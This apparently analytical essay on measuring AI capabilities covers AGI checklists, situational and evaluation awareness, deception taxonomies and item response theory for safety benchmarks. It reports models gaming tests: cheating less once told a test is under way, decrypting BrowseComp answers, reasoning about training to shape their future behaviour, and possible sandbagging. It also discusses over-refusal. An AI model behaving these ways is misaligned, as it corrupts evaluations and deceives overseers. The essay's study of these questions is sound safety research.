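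*A Definition of AGI* also compares a mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". Its diagram of how the abilities feed into one another comes from a model of human cognition. The paper gives no evidence that language models work this way, and its own scores make this doubtful, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term memory storage. The paper also acknowledges that many tasks need several abilities at once. For example, a question about what someone else believes draws on both reasoning and general knowledge. If a model gets it wrong, the score alone can't show which ability was lacking.

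In an earlier benchmark, *M3GIA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) built the human structure of abilities into the scoring. They compiled 1,800 multiple-choice questions in six languages, two-thirds of them with pictures, to measure five CHC abilities. They wrote over half of the questions themselves and took the rest from existing sources such as school exams. They tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, and 480 people, 80 for each language. For each language, they built a factor model from 60 people's scores on 18 types of question and checked it on the other 20 people. They then used the human model to give each AI model a score for "general intelligence ability".

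These scores correlated at more than 0.93 with the models' overall accuracy. Song and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that the models' cognitive structure resembles that of humans to some extent. The correlation doesn't support this, because both measures are totals of the same 18 scores with different weights. If every pair of question types correlated at 0.5, even a total that ignored nine of the types would correlate at 0.97 with the full one. Almost any set of positive weights would have produced a similarly high correlation, whether or not the weights came from human data. Song and colleagues needed to test whether the human loadings held for the models (measurement invariance), but 24 models are too few for that test.

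The separate scores looked unlike a person's. GPT-4o answered 80% of the reading and writing questions correctly, compared with 78% for people, but only 46% of the visual ones, compared with 81%. Its general score in English was 86.5, on a scale where the human average was 100. A psychologist who saw that general score for a person would expect slightly below-average results in every area.

Song and colleagues also noticed that the same two models in each group tended to lead on every ability, and took this as compelling evidence that a general factor had emerged. Model size may be a simpler explanation. When they trained five sizes of one model on the same data, the English score rose from 45.8 for the smallest to 72.9 for the largest.

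### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, presents a second checklist. It draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. It doesn't rely on factor analysis, although Ryan Burnell led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models. The researchers argue that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

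The taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The executive functions include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight.

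The DeepMind team are more careful than Hendrycks and colleagues about structure. They say their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI and that AI systems will have processes that people lack. Current systems already take in text without seeing or hearing it, and some perceive their surroundings by laser. The team also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term because that division describes mechanisms of the human brain. They ask only how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately, so a long context window can qualify as good memory for as long as it works.

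The proposed evaluation has three steps. First, researchers give a system many tasks for each faculty, varying the format and difficulty. The questions should be private, so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, researchers work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages are not combined into an overall score, because splitting a category could raise or lower it.

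Splitting faculties still matters if someone sets a pass mark for the whole profile. The team say that a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. But beating all ten medians is much harder than being an average adult. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one adult in 11 would be above the median on all ten. With 20 faculties, only one in 21 would be above the median on all of them.

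They leave processing speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want researchers to measure it for every faculty, since a self-driving car must recognise a hazard in time to respond. They leave out propensities because covering them fully would need a separate study. Creativity has no category of its own because judgements of quality are subjective, and some of what it requires is already covered under flexibility, knowledge and problem solving.

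The DeepMind team want tasks that isolate each faculty so that researchers can diagnose a model's weaknesses. Poor results on attention tasks can reveal such a weakness only if those tasks have something in common in the model. In Hou and colleagues' study, human groupings of tasks predicted results no better than random groupings. The DeepMind team concede that learning and memory may be hard to test separately, and that nobody has yet shown how weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

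Tools raise the same problem. The team prefer to test a whole system, including any built-in tools, because users will get it in that form. But if a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. This matters only to someone who wants to know whether the system remembers the history, rather than just whether it gets the history right. The team would decide case by case whether to allow tools, and would give people the same ones.

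### The two lists side by side

The table shows where each of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories would fall in CHC theory and in the DeepMind scheme.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Closest CHC ability | Closest part of the DeepMind scheme |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | Perception (reading); generation (writing) |
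| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Reasoning; problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Reasoning; problem solving; executive functions (planning); social cognition (theory of mind) |
| Working memory | Short-term or working memory (Gsm, Gwm) | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) | Memory; executive functions (producing varied ideas) |
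| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | Perception; problem solving (spatial) |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | Perception; generation (speech) |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs) | None, but measured for every faculty |
| None | None | Attention |
| None | None | Metacognition |

No category on either list matches a whole category on the other. Hendrycks and colleagues treat on-the-spot reasoning as a single ability, while the DeepMind team divides the same tasks among four faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues also give knowledge its own category, but the DeepMind team puts it under memory, along with the recall of past events.

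This disagreement does little harm when the lists are used as checklists, as long as both cover the important tasks. But the two lists would conflict if they were read as claims about how cognitive abilities are structured, and there is little evidence to choose between them. The MIT study's result for social tasks was inconclusive, so it offers only slight support for treating social cognition separately from formal reasoning.

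### Scoring the models of 2026

OpenAI announced an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. It compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks set by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The society found evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also stressed that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

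Neither checklist includes a score for Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The DeepMind paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, and suitable tests were scarce when it came out. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps.

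Astra's most impressive results would hardly change its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Its near-perfect result on FrontierMath Tier 4 would add nothing to the ten points for mathematics that GPT-5 already had. Their definition measures whether a system matches an educated adult and deliberately gives no credit for surpassing one. A higher total would have to come mainly from memory, vision and speed. According to Axios, OpenAI's own examples included laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Such tasks show economic value, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave to other measures.

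The ARC-AGI-3 result came closest to testing a single human category. In this test, a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out their rules and goals without instructions. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, said that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency rather than all of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

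Even as a test of fluid intelligence, ARC-AGI-3 produced two very different scores for one model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The model and the type of puzzle were the same, so the 37-point gap came from what the system could retain, which would count as memory under CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the extra software a contortion. If the software were part of the system that people use, the DeepMind team would probably include it and record the higher score.

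## Situational awareness

Both checklists start from what people can do, so neither has a category for working out what kind of AI system one is, and whether somebody is training it, testing it or using it for real work. AI safety researchers call this situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits the term to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The term refers to a model's skill at picking out the general knowledge that applies to itself and its present circumstances, and using it to choose what to do. It does not refer to consciousness. Researchers worry about this skill because a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly everywhere else.

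### Three parts and their nearest human categories

By a common definition, a situationally aware model knows facts about itself, makes plausible inferences about its situation, and acts on both. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Rudolf Laine and colleagues, who published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. The table matches each part of the definition with tasks from SAD and with the closest human category.

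| Part | Tasks in SAD | Nearest human category | What that category misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself | Report its training and limitations; say which actions are possible for it | Domain knowledge | The model must also see that the facts apply to it |
| Present circumstances | Judge whether a text comes from training, testing or real use; pick out its own writing | Social cognition | People never have to work out whether someone is training them |
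| Acting on that knowledge | Follow instructions that depend on what kind of system is reading them | Metacognition | Graders and developers are outside the model's own thinking |

A model can learn that language models stop learning at a certain date the same way it learns that copper conducts electricity. Applying that fact to itself is a further step, and it is harder than it sounds because most of the model's training text predates it.

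A model recognising a test is reasonably similar to a job applicant realising that a friendly chat in the lift is part of the interview. Training is harder to compare with human experience, because a pupil knows they are in a lesson and usually remembers it. A developer can adjust a model after an exchange that the model will never recall, and the adjustment may change its behaviour in very different situations.

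Metacognition is the closest match to the third part, where ability and propensity are also hardest to tell apart. If a model behaves as usual during a test, it may have failed to detect the test, or it may have detected it without changing its behavior.

### Pilots have a different kind

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley described a concept with almost the same name, *situation awareness*, for people who control fast-changing systems, such as pilots. They have to perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. A pilot who misreads the altimeter has lost situation awareness, although she still knows that she is a pilot and that this is a real flight. Some tests of language models follow Endsley. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes one of them, SA-Bench, as covering perception, comprehension and projection.

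*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two concepts. It cites Endsley and then measures situational awareness with four kinds of question: inferring causes, planning how to stack blocks, recognising misuse, and judging which stage of a model's life a text comes from. Only the questions about stages, which come from SAD, fit the safety concept, so a model could get a good score for situational awareness by planning how to stack blocks. Two other SAD tasks count towards "self-awareness" instead.

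Thirty-six people also took a shorter version of the benchmark. The median model beat them on only one of the 13 functions tested, judging the stage. This would be expected if people ordinarily have no use for that skill.

### Tests from 2024 and 2025

SAD has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that none of the questions requires a model to simulate running itself. Laine and colleagues tested 16 models, now long outdated. All beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on certain tasks. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, only partly predicted SAD scores.

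SAD's correlation with MMLU seems a better argument for the view that SAD measures situational awareness in particular than against it. Uuk and colleagues call the correlation moderate and think it casts doubt on that view. But Kearns's 19 subtasks, which supposedly measured different things, correlated at 0.64 on average. A correlation of 0.6 with MMLU would leave 64% of the variance in SAD scores unexplained. Some of that would be noise, but it leaves plenty of room for a separate ability.

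Laine and colleagues also found that chat models did better on SAD than their base models, but had no such advantage in general knowledge. This is stronger evidence because it compares versions of the same model. However, developers train chat models to say that they are AI assistants and who made them, so part of the gain could come from a few memorised facts.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can recognise tests by asking nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into evaluations and real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). A simple human baseline reached 0.92. Since people can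 do this task, it must largely measure the ability to judge a transcript from outside, which a model can do without knowledge of itself.

In the same year, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to the third part. To complete the task in each of their eleven tests, a model had to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment. None of the models reached a worrying level. Uuk and colleagues consider this the methodologically strongest study in their review.

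### Recognising a test and acting on it

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the sorting task with newer models and better controls. They collected 746 transcripts and wrote or borrowed 20 questions, such as whether an interaction seemed to come from a benchmark or from production. For each model they kept the set of up to five questions that worked best on a sample, because questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

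The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, one of coding and one of professional work, it chose "evaluation" 0 to 5% of the time. It did so more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain realistic work. Models also tend to label too much as a test, and in a side experiment they classed genuine coding sessions as tests about half the time. AUROC gives no credit for a general tendency to call everything a test, so it is a better measure than the share of tests a model detects.

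OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports what the o3 model wrote in its reasoning without being asked. During training on capability tasks, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about graders or oversight that the task never mentions, and this increased on both kinds of test. It increased even where o3's reasoning hardly changed in length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. The model also used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell which of the two it had recognised.

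Researchers can separate a model's ability to recognise a test from how it acts on that knowledge by telling it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Both models had the same information, so the difference lay in how they used it. The result is tentative and comes from one environment.

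Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what was being measured moved its success rate in opposite directions. This may agree with peralice's result more than it first appears to, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the objective.

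### One ability or several

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that situational awareness follows from better reasoning. They divide it into five levels: a model recognises that it is an AI, recognises its context, understands its training, reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, and finally models its own behaviour. Their main argument is that the rules of logic are the same for every subject, so a model that gets better at deductions about medicine should also get better at deductions about itself. They also argue that no general method could provably prevent this.

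That is plausible, but rules of logic need premises. Sahoo and colleagues give an example in which a model reasons that safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions, that this conversation does too, and that it is therefore probably a safety test. They call this a syllogism, but it has the same form as "dogs are animals, this is an animal, so it is a dog". The conclusion may still be likely, depending on how common tests are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a safety test, and that 90% of tests and 2% of ordinary conversations escalate. Only about 4% of escalating conversations would then be tests. Better reasoning helps a model do this calculation, but the model needs domain knowledge to supply the figures. Sahoo and colleagues also measure nothing, so they have no data to support their claim that improvement in all kinds of reasoning at once is disproportionately dangerous.

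Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, think studies of situational awareness lump together several phenomena, including memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling, and that current tests don't separate them. A model that recognises a public benchmark, for example, may simply remember it. Of the six studies they assessed, three found evidence for situational awareness and three against. Overall, they judged situational awareness in models up to mid-2025 "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". But if the studies measured different things, it makes little sense to combine them into one verdict. Needham's models could recognise tests even if Phuong's were poor at using knowledge of their own deployment.

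The two positions predict different results on the four tests of a category.

| Test | If it follows from reasoning | If it is several things |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Its tests correlate as closely with reasoning tests as with each other | The tests of each part form a group of their own |
| Stability | The best reasoners lead on every new test of it | The ranking of models depends on the part tested |
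| Separability | It never changes unless reasoning does | One part can change without the others |
| Prediction | A reasoning score forecasts it | Each part needs its own score |

There is little evidence on how the parts of situational awareness group together. Across models, scores for the four kinds of awareness in AwarenessBench have standard deviations between 6.8 and 9.6, and their average has a standard deviation of 6.5. By a rough calculation, the four kinds correlate at about 0.5, much as varied mental tests do in people. The general factor could easily explain this correlation, and it doesn't show whether the parts form groups.

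The best evidence for the reasoning view is that newer models recognise tests better at all three companies. However, newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides reasoning. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the ranking of models could also change with the source of the real conversations, because every model they tried rated text written by Claude as more like real use.

The evidence favours treating situational awareness as several separable abilities. Chat training improved SAD scores without improving knowledge, and the same line of text changed one Fable model's behaviour far more than the other's. Several teams have also altered a model's internal signals of being in a test, and its safety-related behaviour changed. Sahoo and colleagues could reply that most of this evidence concerns propensity, while their argument is about what models are able to do. That is a fair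 reply about recognising a situation, but they would be conceding that acting on that recognition, which is what makes situational awareness dangerous, needs a separate explanation.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore predict its behaviour better than whether it notices the test, but six models are too few to be sure.

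### A model that considered its own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes behaviour that is hard to place in any of these categories. The two researchers work at Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception. While reading transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. Sometimes it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

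Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It matters because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training and so preserve those goals. GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes the same pattern during training, including cases where the model asked for its outputs to be excluded from training or given a negative reward.

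The behaviour draws on domain knowledge about how training works and on something like metacognition, since the model predicts its own future conduct. The closest human case is probably someone who refuses to tell a small lie because it would make the next one easier. But that person expects to form the habit on their own, whereas GLM-5.3 predicted that someone else's training procedure would form it.

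It also fits badly into Sahoo and colleagues' five levels, in which each level builds on the one before. A model's reasoning about how its outputs would change it belongs on the fourth level, and recognising its context belongs on the second. GLM-5.3 seems to have got the context wrong, because it acted on the belief that it was in training when Apollo was testing it. A model can evidently reason about the consequences of being trained without recognising whether it is being trained.

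Højmark and Newman describe update-aware reasoning as both a capability and a propensity. The capability alone is unremarkable, since any model that can explain reinforcement learning to a student could probably say, if asked, what would happen if a developer rewarded a lie. The new finding is that GLM-5.3 raised the possibility unprompted and that this influenced its choices. The behaviour is therefore mainly a propensity and does not belong in any category of mental ability. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during training. If so, a developer should look for it in training records, since a test of the finished model could easily miss something that happens only occasionally.

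### How recognising a test distorts other scores

A high general capability score is a good reason to expect that a model can recognise tests, but it can't replace a direct test of what the model does after recognising one. Fable 5.2 scores ten points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a developer couldn't have predicted from that rise that the newer model would cheat much less after reading one line about a benchmark.

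Li, Xu and colleagues also argue that awareness needs its own test, but their main example is weak. They report a difference of 24.2 in awareness between DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with almost the same score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. This figure can't be a difference in points on the full benchmark, where all 18 models lie within 20.3 points of one another, but it may be a percentage. They also picked this pair because its gap was the largest, which exaggerates how often models with equal general scores differ.

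A model can do better on safety tests by recognising more of them, even if its behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts 34% of the time in real work, where it never suspects a test, and 7% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 12%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 8%, and the developer may announce an improvement in safety.

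Developers cannot assume as a general rule that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, because Hsu and Arnesen found that their models did better in production. A model that misidentifies the purpose of a test can fail it and still behave sensibly at work.

Situational awareness can also make capability scores misleading. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence of skill at web research. A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose.

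Knowing what share of tests a model recognises is therefore not enough to correct its scores. In 43% of automated audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. Developers could estimate this by running each safety test as it stands, with a correct statement of its purpose and with a false one, then comparing all three results with similar decisions in real use.

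## Deception, refusal and truthfulness

Psychologists who build ability taxonomies assume that people taking a test are trying to do well, which makes a score a fair guide to what someone can do. This assumption fails in tests of deception. A model that never lies during a test may be bad at lying, or may be able to lie well but have no reason to. CHC theory does not cover tendencies such as how readily a model lies, and Google DeepMind's list of faculties deliberately leaves them out.

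*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, argues that deception needs an incentive, a capability and a trigger. The incentive usually comes from training, for example when a model can earn more reward by hiding something than by admitting it. The capability consists of perceiving the world and oneself (which includes situational awareness), planning, and carrying out the plan. The trigger is a feature of the situation, such as weak supervision. Only the capability could belong in an ability taxonomy, and it may not need its own category, since planning already counts as an executive function and working out what others believe counts as social cognition.

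The chance that a model deceives someone is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A skilled model that tries in 2% of conversations and succeeds 90% of the time deceives people in 1.8% of conversations. So does a clumsy model that tries in 18% and succeeds 10% of the time. A test that counted only successful deceptions would rate the two models the same, but if the clumsy one became as skilled as the skilled one, it would deceive people nine times as often.

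### Whether lying is a single skill in people

Psychologists can measure skill at lying separately from the tendency to lie by telling people when to lie. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, seated 51 adults in groups of five or six. A card told one member of the group to argue for their real opinion on a topic, such as a smoking ban, or for the opposite opinion. The others then judged whether the speaker meant it. To motivate everyone, the study awarded £50 each to the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge.

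A judge who calls everything a lie will catch every lie without being any good at spotting them. Wright and his co-workers therefore used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which subtracts false alarms from successes:

d′ = *z*(share of lies called lies) − *z*(share of truths called lies).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who labels 60% of lies and 40% of truths as lies has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. A judge who labels 90% of each as lies has a d′ of zero.

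In one study, people who were better at spotting lies also told lies that were harder to spot, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither skill was noticeably related to IQ, so the researchers suggested that people have a "deception-general ability". *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two skills in a second study, with 75 adults.

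The evidence that this ability is separate from intelligence is weak. Only 31 people took the IQ test, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, tested 400 people and found that those with higher fluid intelligence told more convincing lies when speaking. They found no such link for written lies, which people had time to plan and edit. Written lies are the closer comparison for a language model, though a model needs the extra time less than a person does.

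It is also unclear whether people differ reliably in their ability to spot lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* cites a meta-analysis of 247 samples that put the internal consistency of measures of this skill at 0.13. Liars differ more reliably in how detectable they are, at 0.58 according to *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*. Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, and the limit here is about √(0.13 × 0.58) = 0.27. Both of Wright's correlations exceed this limit. Either they are partly luck, or his face-to-face game measures lie-spotting much better than older studies did, few of which let the judge and the liar interact.

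The tendency to lie seems largely separate from the skill. In their review of earlier work, Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues note that people with high scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook) lie more often, but in the 2015 study such people lied no better than anyone else. People who considered lying more acceptable were slightly better at it, with a correlation of 0.25. Wright and colleagues think this may be because they get more practice.

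### Classifying the ways a model can mislead

No existing taxonomy of deception by models is based on an equivalent of Wright's game. The one in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on a reading of the literature. It classifies a misleading output by how far the output serves one of the model's goals, what it misrepresents, and its method, which can be fabrication, omission or "pragmatic distortion" (saying something true in a way that misleads).

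In one of their examples, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may not know that the claim is false. It may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or it may be trying to keep the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a benchmark that only counts false statements can't distinguish between ignorance, habit and strategy.

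Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations count as deception. Shi and colleagues include them because they leave people with false beliefs. Chen and colleagues exclude them because the model gains nothing from them. They think hallucination reflects a lack of capability, whereas deception often emerges as capabilities grow. If they are right, a benchmark that combined the two could show improvement in a model that was becoming more deceptive, because it hallucinated less.

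Shi and colleagues claim only that their categories are useful for organising research, which makes the taxonomy a checklist, like the ones for general intelligence. It works well as a checklist, showing that all 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. But a survey of benchmarks can't answer the structural question of whether a model that fabricates will also omit things.

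### Item response theory

Structure requires scores from many models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 chat models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the properties of each question (item) along with the ability of each test-taker. They used its two-parameter model:

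*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This is the curve that Epoch AI's capability index uses, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. *P* is the chance that a model gives the safe answer, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, which corresponds to the slope in Epoch AI's formula.

If a harmful request has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, a model with *θ* = 0.5 will refuse it half the time. A model with *θ* = 1.5 will refuse it *σ*(2) = 88% of the time, and one with *θ* = −0.5 only 12% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the last two figures would be 62% and 38%, and a single answer would give much less information about the model.

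An item's information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much the item helps locate a model on the scale. For the request with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1.0 for the model at 0.5 and about 0.42 for the model at 1.5, which nearly always refuses. When the most informative question was chosen at each step, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several benchmarks that contain hundreds.

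In the theory, *θ* is an ability, but on a refusal benchmark it is a propensity, because even the model that refuses 12% of the time is able to write a refusal. The mathematics works either way, since it requires only that models differ consistently from one another. But the distinction affects how to interpret a high *θ*, because more of an ability is normally better, while a model can easily refuse too much.

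### Three safety factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate *θ* for each benchmark, then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped.

| Benchmark | What earns a point | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
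| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Giving a truthful answer | Similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | String matching | Contextual harm |
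| Health-ORSC | Handling risky health requests safely | String matching | Contextual harm |

A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit the data very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution passed the usual CFI threshold, at 0.97. Refusal strictness correlated 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures how often models answer harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the three scores would hide this tradeoff. A model that refused everything would score 100%, 100% and 0%, for an average of 67%. A model that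 scored 70%, 70% and 60% would have the same average but be far more useful.

These scores mix a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with its propensity to refuse. The d′ measure from the lying experiments can separate the two. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, and another refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The first would rank higher on HarmBench, but the second is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Its d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, while the first model's is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

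The negative correlations suggest that these models differ much more in strictness than in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If they differed only in that ability, the better models would score higher on both kinds of benchmark, and the correlation would be positive. For a rough estimate, suppose that strictness raises the score on harmful requests as much as it lowers the score on harmless ones, that the ability raises both scores equally, and that strictness and ability are uncorrelated. A correlation of −0.72 then means that strictness accounts for 86% of the variance in each score, so a refusal rate alone mostly reflects how strict the developer chose to make the model.

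### How well the three factors hold up

The evidence for refusal strictness is good. It rests on four benchmarks, and refusal strictness appeared again when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed individual questions instead of benchmark scores.

The truthfulness and contextual harm factors each rest on two benchmarks, which is too few to identify a factor. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, and that correlation alone is consistent with loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 or of 0.58 and 0.90. Do-Not-Answer also tests whether models refuse harmful requests, which has no obvious connection to truthfulness. In Burnell and colleagues' study of 29 early models, TruthfulQA loaded on a reasoning factor, but this analysis had no reasoning tests and so could not show the same pattern.

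All three groups might instead reflect how the benchmarks are scored. Every refusal strictness benchmark uses a language model as the judge, and none of the others does. Both contextual harm benchmarks use string matching, which looks for stock phrases such as those that often begin a refusal. A model that words its refusals unusually would lose points on both, even if it handled the requests safely. Sorting the benchmarks by scoring method would therefore produce exactly the refusal and contextual harm groups, leaving the truthfulness pair. Scoring seems unlikely to explain the strong pattern in refusals, but it could well explain the 0.58 correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The researchers could check by having a language model rescore the existing answers.

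The statistical case for a third factor is also mixed. Eight scores have only 28 correlations, and an exploratory three-factor model can adjust 21 free loadings to fit them, so a high CFI is fairly easy to achieve. RMSEA never met the usual threshold. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When the researchers analysed single questions, two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalises complexity, but a third still helped to predict the answers of models left out of the fitting. They conclude that at least two dimensions are robust, but they cannot clearly decide between two and three.

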